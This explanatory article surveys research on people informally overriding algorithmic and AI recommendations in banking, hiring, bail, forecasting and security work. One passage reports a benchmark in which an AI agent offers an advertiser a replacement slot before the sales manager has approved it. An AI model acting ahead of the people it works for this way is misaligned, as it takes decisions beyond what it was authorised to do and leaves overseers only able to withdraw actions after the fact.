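# Informal overrides of AI recommendations in organisations: consistency, audit trails and learning from disagreement

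## What is an informal override of an AI recommendation?

An informal override occurs when a person departs from an AI system's recommendation without following a set procedure or recording the disagreement or the reason for it. Banks, employment offices, hospitals and computer security teams all use systems that make recommendations but leave the decision to staff. A recommendation is any output that a person may accept, change or reject, such as a credit score, a ranking of job applicants, an alert, a proposed decision or a draft report. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people depart from.

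Lenders needed terms for overrides early because they have scored applicants by formula for decades. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises banks in the United States. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), in a chapter dating from March 2007, uses "override" for an approval or denial that goes against a system's recommendation or guidelines. Approving an applicant whose score is below the cut-off is a low-side override, and declining one whose score meets it is a high-side override. The manual also classifies overrides by the reason for them. An informational override is based on a fact the score leaves out, a policy override on a special rule for certain applications, and an intuitional override on the lender's judgement alone.

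### One loan, from score to decision

Suppose a bank sets its cut-off score at 660 and an applicant scores 648, so the screen shows "decline". The loan officer learns from the file that the applicant started a better-paid job three weeks ago, too recently to appear in the credit data, and approves the loan. In the FDIC's terms this is a low-side, informational override, and it may well be sensible.

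Whether the disagreement is recorded depends on the form the officer fills in next. If the form has a single field for the final decision, the officer types "approved" and doesn't record a reason. The file then holds an amount, an interest rate, a name and a date. The score may be in another database, or a later score may overwrite it. An auditor who opens the file a year later sees no sign of the disagreement. Even an auditor who finds the score of 648 cannot tell whether the officer knew about the new job or simply liked the applicant.

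Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed for People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, describes the same gap in AI-assisted work generally, saying that companies usually capture the outcome but do not always track the disagreement. This claim rests on one practitioner's experience rather than a count of companies.

### Formal and informal overrides

The same approval would be a formal override if the bank had set rules for who may depart from the score and on what grounds, and if the officer had recorded the reason where a reviewer could find it. The FDIC manual tells examiners to look for this kind of arrangement, with limits on exceptions and a procedure for tracking them. Formality is separate from whether the decision is right, so either kind of override can be foolish or can save the bank from an error.

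Procedure may still help. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluation, argues in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that lenders do better to design how evaluators work with the algorithm than to leave it informal. In the experiment, evaluators who could see the algorithm's main explanatory factors did not override it much more often than those who could not, but they were better at choosing which cases to override.

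Staff can also have a formal right to override that is hard or impossible to use in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a profiling algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office who thinks a category is wrong can sign it anyway or look for a less visible way to get the result they think is right.

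### The forms an informal override takes

The quieter ways are fairly few:

- Ignoring an alert. The person closes the warning, or scrolls past it, and carries on. The log looks the same whether someone judged the warning wrong or nobody read it.
- Changing the inputs until the score changes.
- Asking a generative system, one that writes text in answer to a request, again and again until an answer suits.
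- Rewriting a draft so that it reaches a different conclusion, often with most of its words intact.
- Deciding before looking. The person settles the case first and opens the recommendation afterwards, or never. Some organisations ask for a first judgement on purpose and write it down. Where nobody does, a departure from the recommendation looks like a considered rejection of something the person had not weighed.

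Loan records from a large European bank show how staff can get around a rating by changing its inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans from May 2008 to June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) on entered data alone. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could alter the data and request a new rating. On 4 May 2009 one officer entered an application for €4,000, with a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000. The application was rated 12, just missing the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and got an 11. The officer then rejected the application by hand, corrected the debts to €19,000, got another failing rating, changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

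The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, a loan with a passing rating, so they showed no override. The researchers could see the earlier attempts because one little-used risk system archived them all. Some repeat ratings must have been honest corrections of typing errors or old figures. But loans with more attempts defaulted more often, and the officers' bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, with no deduction for defaults. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found the manipulation widespread across officers.

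An employee who changes only the explanation for an AI decision has not overridden it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) follows loan officers at a German bank from 2019 to 2025. They had no power to override automated decisions and often could not understand the stated reasons. They instead gave customers familiar banking reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these did not match the system's rules. The rejections stood, but customers left with a false explanation.

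### Four outcomes

Whether an override helps depends on whether the recommendation was wrong. A person can accept or override a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often each occurred. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Car experts had decided the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly three times in four. The percentages below are shares of all decisions, averaged over the experiment's four equal groups.

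| | System right (75%) | System wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Mistaken acceptance: 15.3% |
| Person overrides | Mistaken override: 20.8% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

The participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and more than two in three of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They showed some discernment, overriding about 39% of the wrong recommendations and about 28% of the right ones. Yet only 63.9% of their final decisions were correct, when accepting every recommendation would have given them 75%. These were lay people pricing cars for a small fixed fee, so the proportions will not carry over to loan officers or doctors. But when a system is usually right, people who override its wrong recommendations at only a slightly higher rate than its right ones will still do worse than if they had accepted them all.

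A single total also cannot replace the four cells. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest version of the screen to 66.9% with the fullest, which added separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. Meanwhile, participants' success in overriding wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That drop on its own could be due to chance, but accuracy rose because people accepted more of the advice, with no sign that they had become better at spotting errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

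Another limitation of the table is that it counts people as accepting a recommendation even if they would have reached the same answer unaided. To avoid this, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) starts from the person's own first decision and counts only cases where the advice conflicted with it. When the two matched, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. Few workplaces record a first decision, so an agreement rate normally includes both people who relied on the system and people who would have given the same answer anyway.

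Correct use means accepting recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong, more often than would happen by chance. Researchers call much the same thing appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything a very accurate system suggests may get good results without meeting that standard, because they are only complying.

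### Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it. The EDPS briefing cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by AI. The radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. People may accept an output because they feel unqualified to judge the data the system handles, or because overriding a recommendation that later proves right would leave them with more to explain than following it. The briefing argues that when people accept outputs for these reasons, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

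The opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, is to discount a system's recommendations, including the correct ones, after seeing it err. Distrust does not guarantee a good override. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX came to distrust its automatic stabiliser control, which sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, but according to the EDPS they still hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. People also reject good advice for reasons other than aversion. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) also lists resentment of being pushed and the wish to protect one's professional standing. The same paper treats needless rejection as the lesser error for community health workers, who fall back on their training and their supervisors. That holds only where the fallback is sound. The car buyers, for example, lost twice as many correct answers through mistaken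 overrides as they gained through corrective ones.

Tolerating a system is different from overriding it. People who tolerate a system sign off or ignore its output without judging it, and leave the system unchallenged even if they don't believe in it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, many employees passed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Tolerance cannot be detected from usage figures. Young (2026) observes in *Adoption Telemetry* that an employee who samples an AI assistant twice a week and one whose work it has reshaped both appear on a dashboard as active users.

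### Consistency, evidence and learning

Informal overrides raise three concerns, and the applicant with the 648 illustrates each. The first is inconsistency, because another applicant with the same score and an equally new job may meet an officer who sticks to the cut-off. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, listed excessive overrides among the inconsistent uses of scoring that the agency's examiners had seen. An article on credit scoring in *Perspectives* warned that inconsistent overrides among similar applicants may amount to unlawful discrimination. Unfairness can also start before any score exists. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* noted that a bank could breach fair-lending rules by helping one applicant, but not others, improve the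 data before it is entered.

The second concern is evidence. A bank that approves many people below its cut-off can no longer easily measure how well the score works, as the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) explains, and a bank that does not record those approvals as overrides may not know that it has this problem. The third concern is learning. The officer's reason included a useful fact, that credit data lag behind job changes, but the people who maintain the scorecard never heard it. A log showing only that recommendations were rejected would not have helped them much. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which covers doctors' overrides of clinical AI, recommends also recording what the doctor did instead, so that the two choices can be compared.

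### When the recommendation is a draft or an action

When an AI recommendation is a score measured against a threshold, an override is easy to define as a decision that differs from the one the score implies. Overrides are harder to define with language models, because their recommendations are part of pages of text that people expect to edit.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a university's security operations centre, the team that checks alerts for signs of a break-in. An AI assistant investigated each alert and drafted a report ending in a recommended action, and an analyst then filed the final version. Across 108 tickets closed in 2026, analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 91% but kept its recommendation on only 69%. On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and filed a report recommending none.

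The wording gives almost no hint of which tickets those were. The researchers scored how much of each draft survived into the filed report, and the median was 94.2% where the analyst had struck out the recommendation, against 97.2% where the analyst had kept it. Anyone monitoring the assistant by text overlap would have taken most of the reversals for light editing. A deleted recommendation was not always a disagreement, either: in two cases somebody had already taken the action. Two researchers had to compare drafts with filed reports ticket by ticket to find all this out, which an ordinary employer is unlikely to do. (Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, so the exact shares may reflect a few people's habits.)

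Many of the reversals had a good reason. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved traffic to a tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the assistant's tools could have supplied that information. Analysts also restarted the investigation in a new thread on 14 tickets. They may equally have done so because the search had stalled or because they wanted a different verdict, and an organisation that keeps only the last thread cannot find out which.

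AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as advise on them, can act before a person has had the chance to accept or reject a recommendation. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office colleagues, simulated a workday in which an agent running on the model Astra 6.2 rebuilt an advertising schedule and offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it. A manager who disagrees at that point has to withdraw an offer instead of rejecting a recommendation, and the withdrawal may appear in the files as just another schedule change.

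## Do people make better decisions when they override the system?

Field studies have found mixed results. Hiring managers, bail judges and merchants at a car parts chain mostly got worse results by overriding a system. Sales forecasters have done slightly better than their software on average, and merchants in a later experiment raised profits by correcting the forecasts behind their stock orders. The overrides that helped tended to come from people who had relevant information the system lacked and gave it the right weight.

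To judge an override, a researcher has to work out what would have happened without it. This is difficult in lending because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Researchers have worked around it by comparing managers who override often with colleagues who rarely do, or by studying courts that assign judges to cases almost at random. Retailers can avoid the problem by running an experiment.

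### Overrides that made results worse

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is an early large-scale study of this question. It covers 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work, with about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires under 445 managers. Each applicant answered an online questionnaire that produced a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of a hire's success was how long they stayed, because the median employee left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. New employees stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the questionnaire.

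A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Each pair of a hired applicant and a higher-rated one left unhired counted as one exception. Because pools differ in size and quality, the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over two greens for a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate across all pools was 22%.

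Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with those of managers at the same site with similar applicants. This is a correlation across managers, because discretion was not assigned at random. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may only mean that applicants rated green had turned the job down. But the pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where that is less likely.

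Hoffman and colleagues also examined how some rejected applicants would have done, using cases where managers passed over a higher-rated applicant one month and hired the same person later. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise.

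Bail decisions allow a stricter test. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, a points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, using factors such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 and release for everyone else. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023; journal version 2025) examined 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

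A judge might override the tool because it is too strict or too lenient for the judge's taste, or because the judge disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill at prediction, so the economists held leniency fixed. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the judge's misconduct rate, M, is the share of those 80 who miss a court date or are rearrested before their case ends. The economists compared M with A, the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If M is higher than A, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

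The judge detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigned judges largely by chance among people arrested at about the same time, so the judges saw comparable defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The economists plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a 100% release rate to estimate how all the defendants below that score would have behaved on release. They repeated this for scores across the range.

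On this measure, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. About 69% did worse than random selection would have, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

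The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, so luck does not explain the gap between them. Years of experience and a law degree made no detectable difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often but differed in which cases they overrode, whereas in the hiring study, managers who overrode more did worse.

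Merchants at an American car parts retailer also lost money by overriding. A data-driven tool identified parts that particular stores should stop stocking, but merchants could keep them. In an experiment covering more than 4,000 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned for each product and the merchant in the rest, so that researchers could compare sales under both choices. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

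### Overrides that helped

The same merchants increased profits on products in the growth stage, when sales were still climbing. Their losses came from mature and declining products. A new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, but a merchant may know which car models are reaching the age at which they need it. For a part that has sold steadily for years, the sales history probably contains most of the relevant information.

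*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a car-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the software.

The opposite result may be partly due to what the merchants were allowed to change. Merchants who override a stocking decision have to be right about demand, margins and the cost of holding stock, whereas those who correct the forecast judge only demand and leave the rest to the algorithm. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in their products and tasks.

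The gain was also very uneven. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* breaks down the results for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two thirds of the net benefit, and the top 20% for 97%. Adjustments to some low-margin products reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 79% of established low-margin products, nearly as often as for high-margin ones, so much of their effort either had no effect on profit or reduced it.

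Sales forecasters in other industries show a similar pattern. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced the initial forecasts, which staff could then adjust. Staff at the food manufacturer adjusted 91% of them. Excluding the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest improvement for a lot of work, given that the drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month.

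*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that large adjustments to forecasts produced most of the gains in accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large changes only when they have solid information, such as a coming promotion, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. They thought forecasters made many of the small changes to show they were still doing their job.

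The direction of the adjustment also mattered. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies moved the forecast the wrong way. For example, the software might predict 600 sales, a forecaster raise the figure to 650 and the company sell 580. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. If the forecasters had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

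The most direct evidence that staff can spot a wrong recommendation comes from child welfare. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a fault in the system produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

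Because of the fault, researchers could identify the wrong recommendations without waiting to see what happened to the children. In the hiring and bail studies, which had no such fault, they had to infer errors from outcomes. But the screeners could still have rejected enough correct scores to cancel the benefit of rejecting wrong ones, as the participants did in the used-car experiment.

### What the person knows and the system does not

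Economists use the term private information for facts that a decision-maker has and the system lacks. The loan officer who learned about a job that began three weeks ago had private information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, distinguishes it from noise, meaning cues that attract attention but predict little. A judge's view of a defendant may combine recorded facts, useful facts that nobody recorded, and noise. An algorithm that sees only the recorded facts misses the useful unrecorded ones, but it is not affected by the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court.

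Hoffman and colleagues built a simple model of this trade-off. In it, a manager's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is whatever else appeals to the manager, and k runs from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for one who ignores the firm's interests. The b term can stand for favouritism or for an honest mistake, such as too much faith in an interview. The manager has a private but imperfect impression of a. Managers make more exceptions when that impression is more reliable, and also when k is higher. Better information should lead to better hires, while bias leads to worse ones. So if information were the only reason for exceptions, the managers who made the most would have the best hires. They had the worst, and bias or error must therefore explain at least some of the exceptions.

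Kesavan and colleagues give an exact condition for forecasts. Write e for the error in the system's forecast and h for the change the person makes. The variance of the error after the change is

Var(e) + Var(h) + 2 Cov(e, h)

which is smaller than the original Var(e) only if Cov(e, h) is below −½ Var(h). Put plainly, people have to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low, reliably enough to outweigh the scatter that their own changes add. Someone who makes changes at random adds scatter and corrects nothing. Someone with real information can still make the forecasts worse by overreacting to it. The car-parts merchants passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 units of variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so the total fell by 1,768.

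As the explanation predicts, the improvement was concentrated in growth products, where past sales are a poor guide. The merchants cut the mean squared error of those forecasts from 5.98 to 2.35 on the study's scale. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth group, so the estimate for them is less precise, but the difference is large and consistent with the merchants' gains on growth products in the 2020 experiment.

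The bail study shows that having information the algorithm lacks does not guarantee better decisions. All the judges received the same report on each defendant, including facts the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number or a court officer's warning that the person was dangerous. The better and worse judges treated the facts in the score almost identically, releasing about the same share of defendants at each level of risk. To see what the extra facts contributed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges made better decisions than the model of their own behaviour, so something outside those inputs was helping them, while the worse judges made worse decisions than their model.

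The worse judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing at which another defendant faced a charge of serious violence committed while on bail, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates did not change detectably. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographics such as race.

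Private information may also be rarer than people think. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting sales. These findings are a reason not to assume that human judgement reflects inside knowledge. Staff who have studied a sales graph for an hour can feel well informed when they have only found an explanation for random variation.

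In Allegheny County, the screeners' advantage could have come from ordinary knowledge of the case. A screener who takes a call hears the allegation directly, while a score corrupted by a fault no longer reflects the facts it is supposed to summarise. When the system has the wrong data, even ordinary knowledge of the case becomes private information that the screener has and the system lacks. The university security analysts had another kind of private information, which was their knowledge of normal campus traffic.

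Medical research offers some support as well. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. In other work they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. They also cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average only when the radiologists had contextual information about the patient too.

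If overrides are worthwhile because people have private information, knowing what the system has already taken into account should help. That would explain why the loan evaluators in Tian Lu's experiment chose their overrides better when they could see the algorithm's main factors. For example, an officer who can see that the score used last year's salary knows that it doesn't reflect this month's.

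### When the decision-maker has another aim

These studies all score decisions against a measurable outcome, but the decision-makers may have cared about something else. A manager might accept that a lively applicant will leave the job early in exchange for faster work. A judge might detain someone for reasons other than the risk of a missed court date. An override would then look like a mistake on the researchers' measure even though it served the decision-maker's purpose.

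At the British retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study, upward adjustments appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. The researchers eventually learned that the forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that sales would probably not exceed, so that stores would not run out, rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. Comparing that number with actual sales was unfair to them. Fildes and Goodwin still criticised the practice, because the forecasters had never defined what they were estimating or worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for. Other managers could easily have mistaken the 550 for a sales forecast.

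Hoffman and colleagues tested whether hiring managers who made exceptions were giving up length of service in return for productivity. For 62,427 workers at six of the firms, they had data on output per hour, a direct measure of speed in jobs that consisted of a single task. If managers were making that trade, those who made more exceptions should have had faster workers. Workers whose manager had an exception rate one standard deviation higher completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out a gain of any real size. Output per hour leaves out some things an employer might value, such as punctuality or getting on with colleagues, but it probably covers a good deal in solitary, repetitive work. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that taking it away could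 demoralise managers.

The reply is stronger in the bail study because the law there gives judges a single aim. They may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct before trial. Judges could still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the original analysis. The worse judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

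That answer does not apply to other courts. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may legally pursue several aims at once, while the tools they see usually predict outcomes relevant to only some of those aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name deterrence and retribution among the considerations that a prediction leaves out. If a judge gives a low-risk offender a long sentence without explaining why, nobody else can tell whether the judge misjudged the risk or thought the crime deserved it.

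Other aims can also make people follow a system they would otherwise override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges standing for re-election became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice would be blamed less if it went badly.

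The objection that a single outcome misses some of a decision-maker's aims does not always favour the person who overrides. Some of those aims are legitimate, such as keeping shelves full or punishing in proportion to the crime, but an organisation would want to discourage others, such as avoiding blame.

### Stronger systems

None of these field studies tested advice from a language model, and most of the tools they covered are simple by the standards of 2026. The bail algorithm, for example, added up points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in criminal justice still use traditional statistics instead of machine learning. One systematic review they cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Tools with those scores make many errors that a well-informed person could correct.

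As a system improves, overriding it profitably becomes harder. Consider a decision with two options and a system that is right with probability p. Suppose people override a share w of its wrong recommendations and a share r of its right ones. Their overrides gain (1 − p)w correct decisions and lose pr, so they come out ahead only if

w / r > p / (1 − p)

With a system that is right 75% of the time, people have to be three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 90% they have to be nine times as likely, and at 99% ninety-nine times. In the used-car experiment the ratio was about 1.4, less than half of what the participants needed. (The formula treats all errors as equally costly. If a missed warning is far worse than a false alarm, a lower ratio is enough for overrides in the cautious direction.)

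Angelova and colleagues found some direct evidence that fewer judges improve on an algorithm as it gets better. They compared judges with both the court's own tool and a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The better model reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. This small improvement in prediction roughly halved the share who beat the algorithm, though the 90% and 95% figures each have a margin of error of several points. The model used the same inputs as the court's tool, so it had gained no access to what the best judges knew, and an estimated 5% of judges still beat it.

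The formula also describes an average over all cases, while private information is useful in particular ones. If a system's data are six weeks old, it can be right 99% of the time overall and still be wrong about most applicants who changed jobs this month. An officer who overrides it only for those applicants can easily meet the threshold, but one who overrides it whenever an application feels wrong almost certainly cannot. A stronger model with the same old data would keep making that error, while even a weak one would avoid it if the bank connected it to payroll records. The officer would then need other information that the system lacks to improve on its decisions.

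## How do informal overrides make like cases come out differently?

A scoring system gives two people with the same recorded facts the same recommendation. If staff can override that recommendation without giving a reason, the outcome also depends on who opens the file and when. It can depend on the person's race or neighbourhood too, even if nobody in the organisation intends that. The best measurements come from American courts, whose records let researchers compare judges, dates and defendants.

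### Two officers and one average

Suppose a bank's system recommends declining 1,000 applicants, and two loan officers each receive 500 of the files. The first officer overrides the system and approves 10 applicants, or 2%. The second approves 100, or 20%. An applicant is therefore ten times as likely to be approved by the second officer as by the first. The bank's monthly report shows only the combined override rate of 11%, which looks unremarkable.

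Some difference between officers is bound to arise by luck, because one may happen to receive more deserving files. If both were equally inclined to override, at a rate p of 11%, the standard deviation of each officer's rate over n = 500 files would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.11 × 0.89/500) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. Luck would therefore leave most officers between roughly 8% and 14%. These two are each nine points from the average, more than six standard deviations, so chance cannot explain the gap.

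A difference in caseload could still explain the difference between the two officers. Perhaps the second officer handles people who narrowly missed the cut-off, or self-employed applicants whose income the system assesses poorly. The bank can find out by assigning files to the officers at random for a few months. Comparing the officers only on applicants with similar scores is easier but less conclusive, since the files may differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

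When officers have handled only a few files, comparisons of their override rates should wait for more. With 20 files each, the standard deviation of the rate is about seven percentage points, so an officer who overrides none may have the same habits as one who overrides four.

### Differences between people

Kentucky's courts closely resemble the two-officer example, but on a statewide scale. Pretrial officers scored each defendant by adding up points for the answers to 12 questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, in which a new charge while another case was pending added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommended decision for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but left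 the final choice to the judge.

Judges varied widely in how often they overrode recommendations to release defendants without requiring money. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, calculated how often each judge granted such release to low- and moderate-risk defendants, all of whom had that recommendation. Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37%, and so overrode the recommendation about two times in three. These are raw rates, and judges in different counties see different defendants, so some of the spread may reflect caseload.

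A bail decision can determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 who could not pay the $7,500 bail his judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The same brief found a similar spread in Virginia, which adopted a risk tool for non-violent offenders in 2002. The tool identified the lowest-risk people among those facing jail or prison for drug, theft or fraud offenses, and recommended an alternative such as probation or a shorter jail term. The strictest judges followed the recommendation for about 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient judges followed it for almost 70%. County rates ranged from about 15% to 72%, with no regional pattern. Some judges may have had few local alternatives to jail, but rates were low even in many of the most populous counties.

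Judges in Virginia could easily leave these disagreements unexplained. They had to justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) explains that the risk tool only added the alternative to the sentences that counted as complying. A judge who ignored the recommendation and imposed the ordinary jail term still complied, and so did not have to give a reason. The state's sentencing commission received forms showing both the recommendation and the sentence, so it could count the disagreements but not learn the reasons for them. Its annual report put statewide compliance with the guidelines at around 80%, a figure that hid the differences between judges much as the bank's 11% does.

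Staff can also avoid a recommendation by not asking for one. Only about 70% of the Virginia offenders who appeared eligible had a risk assessment. The researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad, but the commission's staff told them that courts were less likely to complete the form when the prosecutor had already agreed a sentence with the defence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration courts that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random, without any algorithm. Overrides therefore bring back variation that the tool was partly meant to remove. The same review describes a study of bail decisions in which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The additional people whom stricter judges jailed came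 from all levels of predicted risk, so these judges were not simply applying a lower risk threshold.

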